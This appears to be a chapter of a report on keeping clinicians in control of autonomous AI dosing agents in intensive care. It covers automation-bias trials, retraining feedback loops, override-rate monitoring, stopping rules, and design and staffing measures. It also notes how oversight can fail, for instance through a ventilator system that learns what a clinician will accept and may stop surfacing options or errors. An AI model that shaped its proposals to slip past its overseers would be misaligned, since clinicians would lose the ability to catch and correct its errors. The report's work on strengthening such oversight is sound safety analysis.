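Doctors might notice a faulty policy sooner by watching how their patients do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with an invented disease and an unproven drug. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug's effect was the same in both groups, so the labels were false.

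In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 different doctors, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
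|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld an effective drug from about ten more patients in the "less sensitive" group than in the other group, so about five fewer patients recovered. Doctors who viewed AI more favourably or thought the classification more reliable did not treat patients significantly differently. In the second experiment, doctors believed the false labels and also believed that a useless drug worked.

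In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps the doctors judged the drug by its apparent successes and gave little thought to what happened without it. In the first experiment, only about three of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive were untreated, so the doctors had little basis for comparison. Intensive care doctors who accepted nearly all of an agent's doses would have just as little.

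Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been right to defer. The doctors knew nothing about the disease and had not been told whether the AI had been validated, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Each doctor also saw only fairly weak evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, a typical doctor treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, chance alone would make the recovery rates differ by ten percentage points or more for roughly half of the doctors.

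That defence is weaker for the second experiment. The average doctor in it saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and the two groups recovered at similar rates. That is enough to cast serious doubt on a rating near 50, let alone 68. Vinas and colleagues also argue that the ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries.

The task was much simpler than treating patients. Doctors had no patient histories and only one yes-or-no decision to make, and the researchers recruited them through an online platform where they reported their own profession. All saw labels attributed to AI, so the experiments can't show whether labels from a colleague would have misled them less. Intensive care doctors have far more information about each patient, which might help them. But they don't learn within seconds whether a dose worked, and they rarely see 60 patients with the same condition in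 a row.

Even a perfectly rational doctor might not learn how good a machine's advice is. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor can check the advice only after acting, for example by taking a biopsy, and so learns nothing about the machine from cases where they do nothing. In some situations, the doctor never learns how good the machine is and keeps overruling it some of the time.

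### How use of the agent changes the evidence

A hospital that collects enough outcomes still has to work out what caused them. Doctors accept some of the agent's doses, change others and delay others, so patients receive a joint policy of doctor and agent. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet represent it as

π_eff = θπ_alg + (1 − θ)π_base

where π_alg is the agent's policy, π_base is what doctors did before, and θ is the probability that they follow the agent at each decision. They show that the mixture can do better or worse than either policy alone.

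In an invented example, the agent withholds fluid in the first hour and starts a vasopressor in the second, and 80% of patients survive. Doctors working alone give fluid first and don't start a vasopressor, and 75% survive. A doctor who follows the agent only in the first hour gives neither treatment, while one who follows it only in the second gives both. Suppose that 60% survive in either case:

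| How often doctors follow the agent | Patients who survive |
|---|---|
| Never | 75% |
| Half the time | 69% |
| 80% of the time | 73% |
| 90% of the time | 76% |
| Always | 80% |

Doctors who followed this good agent four times out of five would lose more patients than if they had ignored it. The opposite problem is more dangerous for autonomous control. If doctors' overrides correct a poor policy, patients do well and the agent appears safe, but those corrections disappear when the hospital lets it act alone.

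Retraining on the new records can worsen the problem. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts that a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure has a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do similar patients, so the retrained model predicts a survival rate of zero for this group.

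A useful model can also appear to fail. If it predicts that a patient's blood pressure will drop and staff prevent the drop, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that retraining on such records may remove the signals that made the model useful.

*Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which clinicians accept an algorithm's wrong advice and the algorithm then relearns the error from their decisions. A similar loop could affect a dosing agent. A rule against rare treatments would block the AI Clinician's 848 mL recommendation, which rested on six survivors. But if doctors followed that advice a hundred times, the treatment would no longer be rare and the rule would not block it.

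The hundred new outcomes might correct the agent's estimate, since some of those patients would probably die and end the treatment's perfect record. But a fair estimate also needs similar patients on the usual treatment, and these become scarcer as doctors defer to the agent more often. Overrides can also mislead the agent. If doctors mostly override it when a patient worries them, the patients they override it for will die more often, and the agent may learn to treat the doctors' doses as harmful.

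Checking whether a model's predictions come true may not reveal the harm caused by using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy, even though these tumours respond best to it. These patients then die even earlier, and the model becomes better at distinguishing those who will die from those who will survive.

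Practice also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and methods of measurement change. If better antibiotics cut the unit's mortality from 20% to 19% while the agent raises it by two percentage points, the hospital sees a rise of only one point. Detecting that rise by comparison with old records would take about four times as many patients as detecting a two-point rise. Comparison with a group treated without the agent during the same period avoids this problem, since better antibiotics would help both groups.

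### Testing in stages

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* sets out six stages of evidence, or rungs. For a sepsis agent, they might look like this:

| Rung | Question |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, doses and reward make clinical sense? |
| Identification | Can the old records support a fair comparison of treatments? |
| Estimation | Does the policy appear to do better than clinicians? |
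| Stress testing | Does that result hold for other hospitals, patient groups and rewards? |
| Prospective study | Does the agent help when staff use it? |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? |

The lower rungs remain necessary even after success on a higher one. Nearly all RL work in intensive care is on the first four rungs, although the AI Clinician's two hospital studies were attempts to reach the fifth.

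Prospective testing can begin in shadow mode, where a mistake harms nobody. Li and Albert-Smet (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, proposed giving clinicians and an agent the same patient histories and estimating the accuracy and uncertainty of both. Running on live data also exposes technical faults. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. Most of the models performed several percentage points worse than they had on old records, possibly because some of the archived data were not yet available when the models ran live.

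Shadow mode can reveal a small bias in dosing much sooner than a comparison of deaths can. Suppose an agent recommends an average of 25 mL an hour more fluid than doctors give, with a standard deviation of 150 mL an hour between patients. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 280 patients, or about seven months in the unit with 500 patients a year. This wouldn't show which doses are better, because patients in shadow mode receive the doctors' treatment and the results of the agent's doses are never seen.

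A trial can answer that question. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use a model or do without it. This keeps doctors from applying what they learn from the model to patients in the comparison group. But patients in the same unit share staff and habits, so each one adds less information. The number of patients required is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ measures how alike they are. With 500 patients per unit and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is about 6, so a trial that would have needed 6,500 patients per group needs about 39,000. Balcarcel and colleagues also point out that a trial can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

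Hospitals might instead expand an agent's authority gradually, as Utah is doing with a much safer treatment. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI prescribes any of eight acne medicines that patients apply to the skin. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), human review becomes lighter in three stages:

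- For the first 100 patients, prescriptions need approval before they go out.
- For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them every week.
- After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that its rules require it to refuse or hand over. After a severe adverse event, every prescription goes back to human review.

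The automatic return to full review would suit a dosing agent well, but other parts of the plan would be harder to copy. A weekly review can catch an unsuitable acne cream before it does much damage, but it would come far too late for a wrong vasopressor dose. Even after 100 patients without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. Agreement with physicians is also a poor measure for fluid doses, because doctors differ widely on them. Utah excludes emergency care and unstable patients from its pilots.

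### Monitoring doses and overrides

After launch, a hospital can watch the agent's doses for sudden changes, such as a rise in the share of patients on vasopressors. It should also record what doctors do with the recommendations. A low override rate looks reassuring, but it can mean that the agent is good or that doctors have stopped checking. Here are two invented agents, each of which has issued 1,000 doses:

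| | Good agent, attentive doctors | Poor agent, inattentive doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe doses | 20 | 100 |
| Unsafe doses overridden | 16 | 5 |
| Safe doses overridden | 34 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Unsafe doses that reach patients | 4 | 95 |

The override rate is the same in both units, but one lets through more than twenty times as many unsafe doses as the other. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because doctors may have learned that the agent is reliable or simply grown used to it.

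To tell these situations apart, the hospital could ask independent doctors to choose doses for a random sample of patients without seeing the agent's advice. It could then check whether the doctors on duty had overridden the recommendations that the reviewers considered unsafe. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends recording response times as well. If doctors approve most doses within two seconds, they are probably not looking at the chart.

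A high override rate is also hard to interpret. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants overrode the software's recommendations 71% of the time and reduced profitability by 5.8%. But their overrides improved profits for newer products, for which the software had little data. Doctors might likewise improve on an agent's advice for unusual patients and make it worse for common ones, so a hospital should assess the results of overrides separately for different kinds of patients.

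### Stopping rules and rollback

Monitoring shortens the delay only if someone acts on the results. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which advises pathology departments, recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance. If results crossed a threshold, the department would investigate or, if patients might be in danger, suspend the software. The paper treats retraining as an option once the department has found the cause. Waiting until then would help avoid the loops that Balcarcel and colleagues describe.

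Setting the thresholds in advance also prevents managers from explaining away each bad month. But the rules have to account for repeated checks. If a hospital tested each month's mortality separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect real harm. It therefore makes sense to use a sensitive threshold to start an investigation and a stricter one to stop the agent, though a plainly dangerous dose should stop it at once.

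Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the software or to care without it. The hospital needs a record of which version recommended each dose to identify the patients the fault affected. An earlier version is safe only if it lacks the fault, and two versions trained on the same records may share it. Staff must also decide how to treat each patient already receiving doses the software recommended.

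## Design choices that help clinicians intervene in time

Stopping rules and rollback protect future patients once a hospital knows that a policy is faulty. Before that, each patient depends on a clinician who notices that something is wrong, judges that the agent's dose is the cause and stops it. Designers can make each step easier, but this usually takes staff time, adds alarms or leads clinicians to reject some good doses. Researchers have tested a few design choices with clinicians, mostly in diagnosis. Others are proposals based on why clinicians correct errors late.

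### Deciding before seeing the advice

A doctor who records a dose before seeing the agent's can compare the two, which should make the agent's dose easier to judge. Columbia DBMI describes physicians who deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, which supports this idea.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a trial of 70 American doctors in which AI support raised diagnostic scores. Some doctors saw the opinion of a customized GPT-4 before working on a case, and others wrote down their own answers first. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient. Among doctors who answered first, scores on these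 parts rose after they saw the AI's opinion in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, and the AI did better on the cases than unaided doctors, so deferring to it was usually the right choice. The trial therefore can't show whether answering first protects doctors from bad advice, which is the main reason to have them answer first.

Doctors who answered before consulting the AI took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. The order also affected the AI's answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system, which tended to agree with them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases,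 the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A dosing agent should therefore calculate its dose before it receives the doctor's.

In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, every doctor chose a dose before seeing the advice, and doctors still changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials afterwards. Recording a dose first does not remove the influence of advice. It may have reduced that influence, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

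Choosing a dose for every patient every hour would take doctors away from other work and defeat much of the purpose of an agent that acts alone. Doctors could instead write down, at the start of the shift, the dose at which they would want a call, which takes less time. A doctor who writes "0.20" at 8 pm has made that judgement before the agent's rising doses can make 0.20 look normal.

### A warning light for doubtful advice

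In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues tried to help doctors tell good advice from bad. All 72 doctors had been trained to use language models, for at least ten hours according to the trial's registration. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

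Some doctors, chosen at random, saw only the recommendations, while the rest also saw two cues. One cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, to give doctors a rough idea of what to expect. The other rated the recommendation for the case at hand with a number and a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average from three language models of different families.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), as marked by reviewers who did not know which doctors had seen them. If the cues helped only in the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. In the same team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given flawed advice scored 14.0 points lower than those given sound advice. The cues may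 therefore recover a good part of the loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

Qazi and colleagues call the cues a nudge, but the traffic light also gave doctors new information by showing how three other models rated the advice. That could be why it helped when explanations of a dose have done little. The trial can't settle this because the same doctors got both cues.

A hospital could add a similar light to a dosing agent by having other models rate each dose. Doctors could read the light in a second, but it would sometimes turn red for a good dose, and a green light on a bad dose might make them less careful than having no light. The rating models would also have to learn from different evidence than the agent did, or they might share its mistakes.

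### Offering several doses

When an agent recommends a single dose, the easiest response is to accept it. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) instead trained an agent with a *set-valued policy*, which offers every treatment estimated to be nearly as good as the best. The doctor then has to choose, and can use facts the agent lacks, such as a history of heart failure.

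The difficulty is in defining "nearly as good" when more decisions will follow. Tang and colleagues require that

V^π(s) ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s)

V*(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy. V^π(s) is the expected return if the doctor picks the worst treatment on offer, now and at every later step. ζ is the tolerated loss, such as 0.05 for 5%.

The toy patient with low blood pressure shows why the later steps matter. Raising the vasopressor had a value of 8 and holding it 7.2, so a tolerance of 10% seems to allow either. But the 7.2 assumes that someone raises the dose an hour later. If the doctor picks "hold" every hour, the pressure stays low and the return is 0. Tang and colleagues' method accounts for such repeated choices, but their proof that it works covers only problems in which a patient never returns to an earlier state, and real patients do return.

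Tang and colleagues tried the method on the records of 20,940 sepsis patients, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. With a tolerance of 5%, half of the patient states had more than one acceptable treatment. Sicker states had fewer options on average, so doctors would have the least choice for the patients they worry about most. The agent also sometimes rated very high doses of both treatments as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that treatment made little difference, but confounding could produce the same result. A doctor choosing between such opposite treatments would not get much help from a list that rated them nearly the same.

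That study did not test the sets with clinicians. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with 1,600 people playing a computer game about containing a wildfire. Players chose which burning square to deal with next, and the software blocked the squares that an AI agent rated poorly. Players with restricted choices scored about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI agent alone. The second margin is small, but it means the players improved on the score of an agent that was much better at the game than they were.

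This approach would be hard to copy in a hospital. The researchers found the best degree of restriction by comparing many settings over thousands of games, which nobody could do with patients. The players could choose only from the options the agent left them, but a doctor must be free to choose a dose it has ruled out. In the closest test with critical care physicians, a 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, those given two or three options did hardly better than those given no advice. On present evidence, offering a set of doses is a reasonable way to show that the agent rates them similarly, but it is not a proven way to catch the agent's errors.

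### Targets set by clinicians

Clinicians can also set the strategy themselves and leave only the titration to the machine. This makes the machine's performance easier to judge, because anyone at the bedside can compare the blood pressure with the target. This arrangement also has the best evidence, though it comes from conventional controllers. In a two-hour trial after heart surgery described by Baykuziyev and colleagues, blood pressure was too low for 1.4% of the time with a controller and 12.5% with ordinary care. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues rated the certainty of the combined evidence on pressure control as moderate, and warned that results from short, closely supervised trials may look better than those in ordinary use.

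When doctors prescribe a target, the agent can no longer discover a better balance of fluid and vasopressor, which is what the AI Clinician was built to do. A target also does not help them detect internal bleeding. Doctors could prescribe a maximum dose along with the target, such as a MAP of 65 to 70 with a call to the doctor if noradrenaline passes 0.20 µg/kg/min.

### Approval for large or irreversible changes

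Some systems wait for a clinician's approval before every change. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for ventilators. Language models look for abnormalities, set goals, decide whether to change anything and propose new settings. Fixed rules check the proposal for safety, and then a clinician accepts or rejects it. A clinician who rejects it gives a reason, and the system revises only the part of the plan that the reason concerns.

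In a review of 100 adjustment cycles, experts gave the system an overall score of 4.11 out of 5 when it used GPT-5.2, compared with 2.63 when the same model worked alone. The experts rated proposals for patients in old records, so the scores do not show whether clinicians at the bedside would catch more errors. The system took an average of 305 seconds per cycle when it ran small models on a single graphics card. That may be fast enough for a planned change of ventilator settings but not for treating a sudden drop in blood pressure.

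The system also learns each clinician's preferences, such as for small steps. Over 100 cycles with one clinician, rejections tended to fall. This saves time, but a system that learns what a clinician will accept may also stop proposing options the clinician should consider, and its remaining errors may be ones the clinician does not notice.

Requiring approval only for changes that are large or hard to undo would interrupt staff less often. Suppose the agent may raise noradrenaline by up to 0.05 µg/kg/min and needs approval for more. If this limit applied to each step separately, an agent adding 0.02 every ten minutes could raise the dose by 0.12 in an hour without approval. The limit should therefore apply to the total increase since a person last approved the dose. While waiting for approval, the agent can still raise the dose up to the limit, so a patient whose blood pressure really has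 fallen gets some treatment.

Fluid needs a stricter rule because staff cannot easily remove it once it has been given. If the agent gives 100 mL an hour and needs approval after every 500 mL, a doctor will review the fluid every five hours. The doctor might catch an error of 25 mL an hour at that review, but 500 mL looks so ordinary that they may well approve another 500 mL.

### Authority that expires

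A hospital could also let the agent's authority lapse after a few hours unless a doctor examines the patient and renews it. This helps doctors notice errors because it brings them to the bedside even when no alarm has sounded. It is most useful for errors that the treatment hides.

If an error starts at a random moment and doctors can catch it only at renewals, it lasts on average

T/2 + (1/p − 1)T

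T is the time between renewals and p is the chance of catching the error at each one. The first term is the average wait for the first renewal, and the second is the extra time caused by renewals that miss the error. The table uses the 83% catch rate from the simulation for gross errors and an assumed 20% for hidden ones. It also gives the time that one doctor would need for 12 patients during a 12-hour night, at the 5.4 minutes per patient that doctors took in the simulation:

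| Renewal every | Gross error lasts | Hidden error lasts | Doctor's time per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.4 hours | 9 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 4 hours | 2.8 hours | 18 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 8 hours | 5.6 hours | 36 hours | 1.6 hours |

Renewing every two hours would take up more than half the night. Doctors would probably cope by tapping "renew" without examining anyone, and p would fall towards zero. Renewing every four hours is more realistic, particularly if one renewal coincides with the ward round, but it still protects poorly against hidden errors unless something makes them easier to see.

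The pump should keep running if nobody renews in time. It can hold the current dose and sound an alert, because a late doctor is probably busy with another emergency.

### Showing signs that count against the agent

A good display helps staff notice trouble before it sets off an alarm. In the bleeding ulcer example, an alert for a doubled noradrenaline dose would have sounded after two hours and 600 mL of blood loss, instead of four hours and 1,200 mL. It would also sound for patients with worsening infections, who are probably more common. But those alerts would rarely waste time, because a doctor should see any patient who needs twice as much vasopressor as two hours earlier, whatever the cause.

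The screen should also show the blood pressure reading the agent is using and how old that reading is. In the stalled-feed example, "50 mmHg, 14 minutes old" next to a monitor showing 100 would reveal the fault to anyone who looked. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that users be able to see which mode a device is in and when it switches. Users should also know how to tell when the device is near its limits, for example when it is giving the maximum dose and the patient is not responding.

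Ideally, staff would also know which findings should make them doubt the dose. The screen could display the predicted response, such as a rise in blood pressure from 50 to 65 mmHg within ten minutes. If the reading does not change, the drug may not be reaching the patient, the reading may be false or the dose may be wrong. For problems that develop more slowly, the screen could list warning signs such as falling urine output or cool skin.

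The explanations in the simulation mostly gave reasons to accept the recommended dose. A list of reasons to reject it might be more useful to a doctor checking for errors, but doctors might pay it just as little attention.

### Stopping and taking over

Stopping the agent should take one action, without a password or a menu. The harder question is what the pump should do next. The FDA uses the term *fallback mode* for the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally, and a clinician's stop button needs a similar state. Suppose the agent has raised noradrenaline from 0.10 to 0.30 µg/kg/min when someone presses the button:

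| What the pump does | If the patient needs 0.10 | If the patient needs 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the drug | Pressure may drop sharply | Pressure may collapse |
| Holds 0.30 | Overdose continues | Treatment continues |
| Returns to 0.10, the last approved dose | Error corrected | Patient gets too little |

Holding the current dose is safer when the agent has lost its sensor and nobody is in the room. Returning to the last approved dose makes more sense when a nurse at the bedside has decided that the agent is wrong. Stopping the drug is the worst choice in both situations. The override button could therefore hold the current dose and offer the last approved dose with a second tap. Neither dose will stay right for long, so someone has to take over the titration.

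After staff stop the agent, it should not restart by itself, because it may still have the false reading that caused the problem. But a doctor should be able to restart it after a quick check. Staff will interrupt good treatment more often if the agent is easy to stop, and a quick restart keeps each unnecessary interruption to a few minutes.

Clinicians need warning before they have to take over from the agent. A quarter of the responses that Bonafide and colleagues timed in intensive care took more than 14 minutes, so a warning five minutes before the agent reaches its maximum dose would often come too late. In the bleeding example, a warning at 60% of the maximum would have given clinicians about an hour. The warning should include the current dose, how it has changed and why the agent is handing over, so that the nurse does not have to work this out while blood pressure falls.

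Sudden failures give no warning, so the fallback has to be safe for as long as it takes a person to arrive, which may be 15 minutes or more on a bad night. If no fallback is safe for that long, the agent should run only when someone is nearby.

### Staffing and practice

Even an excellent interface helps only if someone can act on what it shows. Festor and colleagues conclude that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only if those doctors can reach a senior. A junior who reviewed one dose an hour for each of 12 patients, and asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, as juniors in the simulation did, would call the senior about eight times an hour. An agent that requests approval only for large changes would reduce the number of calls considerably.

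Nurses should be able to stop the agent without asking a doctor. In the stalled-feed example, correction took 29 minutes. The nurse spent ten of those minutes working out that the agent was at fault and five getting a doctor to agree. If the screen let the nurse identify the fault in one minute and the nurse could act alone, correction would take 15 minutes. Nurses will sometimes stop a good dose, but the doctor can restart it.

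The authority to stop the agent should not include the authority to override someone else's decision to stop it. The simulated nurse persuaded two junior doctors to allow a dose they had just rejected as unsafe. Festor and colleagues hypothesise that a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limits and legal position could have prevented this. A simpler safeguard is a rule that anyone may stop the agent but only a doctor who has examined the patient may restart it.

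Staff also need practice in setting doses by hand. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 kidney physicians who had tried a risk-prediction system. Some worried that young colleagues would rely on AI and not develop their own instinct. A unit could turn the agent off for one shift in ten. Patients on that shift would have less steady blood pressure, but nurses would remain able to take over when the agent fails. Juniors may need more manual shifts because they have to learn the skill, not just maintain it.

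Drills let staff practise catching gross errors, which they will rarely see if the agent performs well. The FDA suggests that trainees may need to experience automation failures, missed alarms and their own complacency during practice. In a simulator, an instructor can introduce a false pressure reading or a hidden haemorrhage and time the staff's response. On a real ward, planted errors would be acceptable only if the pump could not carry them out.

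Drills can also measure how well staff supervise, though a few are not enough. If staff catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. Estimating it to within ten points either way takes about 60 drills. Staff will also behave differently if they know a drill is coming, so results from a scheduled training day will probably overstate the true rate.

### Responsibility without control

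A serious objection to all these measures is that human oversight protects the manufacturer and the hospital more than the patient. A hospital could install the buttons, record a doctor's name as supervisor and blame that doctor for harm that nobody could have prevented.

The doctors Samhammer and colleagues interviewed agreed that the treating physician is responsible for decisions. But they also described a situation in which a measurement affects treatment only through the physician's conscious decision. That description fits an advisory system, but not an agent that changes a dose while the doctor is resuscitating another patient.

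A supervisor has real control only if four conditions hold:

- **Time.** The doctor can reach the patient, or a reliable display, before the dose does serious harm.
- **Information.** The doctor can see at least one measurement that does not come through the agent's own data feed, and knows what the agent has changed.
- **Skill.** The doctor can recognize a bad dose and set a better one by hand, and has shown this in drills.
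- **Authority.** The doctor or nurse can stop the agent without permission and without having to justify each stop to a manager who wants a low override rate.

If any one of these conditions is not met, clinicians supervise the system in name only. For example, a skilled doctor with a stop button cannot correct an overdose that no display shows. Similarly, when a device's instructions tell the user to recognize danger and intervene, the FDA recommends that manufacturers provide test results showing that relying on the user adequately controls the risk.

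People should be held responsible for what they can control. A doctor who ignores a clear warning with time to act is responsible for the result. But much of the blame belongs to the hospital if it gave that doctor 30 patients, or to the manufacturer if it hid the age of the data. Sharing responsibility may let everyone escape it. The hospital can reduce that risk by writing down beforehand who checks what, and by logging the agent's doses, its data and the staff's responses. The law on who must oversee these systems does not settle how to divide blame in a particular case, but the log would give investigators the facts.

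### One night under two designs

In this invented example, one doctor and several nurses on a unit care for 12 patients on noradrenaline from 8 pm to 8 am. An autonomous agent aims for a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of at least 65 mmHg in every patient.

Under the weak design, the agent may set any dose up to 0.50 µg/kg/min, and its authority has no time limit. The screen displays the current dose and pressure. Only the doctor can stop the agent, and must use a menu to do so.

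Under the strong design, the agent needs approval to raise the dose more than 0.05 above the last approved dose, and a doctor must examine each patient and renew the agent's authority every four hours. The screen shows the reading in use, the change in dose over several hours and signs that should raise doubts. Any nurse can stop the agent and restore the last approved dose.

Three things go wrong. At 10 pm, a fault sends the agent an old pressure reading of 50 for the patient in bed 4, whose true pressure is 72. The fault also stamps the reading with the current time, so the screen doesn't show that it is old. At 1 am, the patient in bed 9 starts to bleed from an ulcer. At 6 am, the bed 2 patient's infection flares up and their pressure really does fall to 50. The patients in beds 4 and 2 start on 0.10, and the patient in bed 2 now needs 0.30.

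| Patient | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| Bed 4, false reading | Dose rises to 0.30. Pressure is normal again after 29 minutes. | Dose rises to 0.15 and the agent requests approval. A nurse compares 50 with the monitor's 72 and restores 0.10. Pressure is normal after about 10 minutes. |
| Bed 9, bleeding | Dose climbs to 0.50. The alarm sounds at about 5 am, after 1,200 mL of blood loss. | The agent requests approval at about 2:10 am and again at 3 am. The doctor finds the bleeding at 3 am, after 600 mL. |
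| Bed 2, real fall in pressure | Dose rises to 0.30 at once. Pressure recovers in about 5 minutes. | Dose rises to 0.15. The doctor approves 0.30 after 8 minutes, and pressure recovers about 5 minutes later. |

The strong design does not work perfectly even in bed 9. The doctor examined the patient for the midnight renewal, when there was nothing to find, and approved the 2:10 request assuming the infection was worse. A proper examination came only at 3 am, prompted by a doubled dose and falling urine output shown side by side on the screen. If the doctor had approved that request too, the 4 am renewal would have been another chance to catch the problem, after 900 mL.

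The strong design does worse in bed 2, where the patient spends about eight more minutes with low blood pressure because the doctor is busy. The unit could let nurses approve a larger increase after confirming the pressure with an arm cuff, which would shorten the delay but give them another task.

The strong design also takes far more work. Three renewals for each of 12 patients require 36 examinations. If the agent also requests approval three times per patient, the doctor has 72 tasks in 12 hours, or one every ten minutes. These take 4.3 hours in total, at 5.4 minutes per renewal and 106 seconds per approval, the median time per case in the 2026 sepsis experiment. A doctor with two unstable patients and a new admission may not have that long, and will start to approve requests without looking. The agent would then reach 0.50 in bed 9 with the doctor's approval at every stage, and the bleeding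 would probably go unnoticed until the alarm at 5 am.
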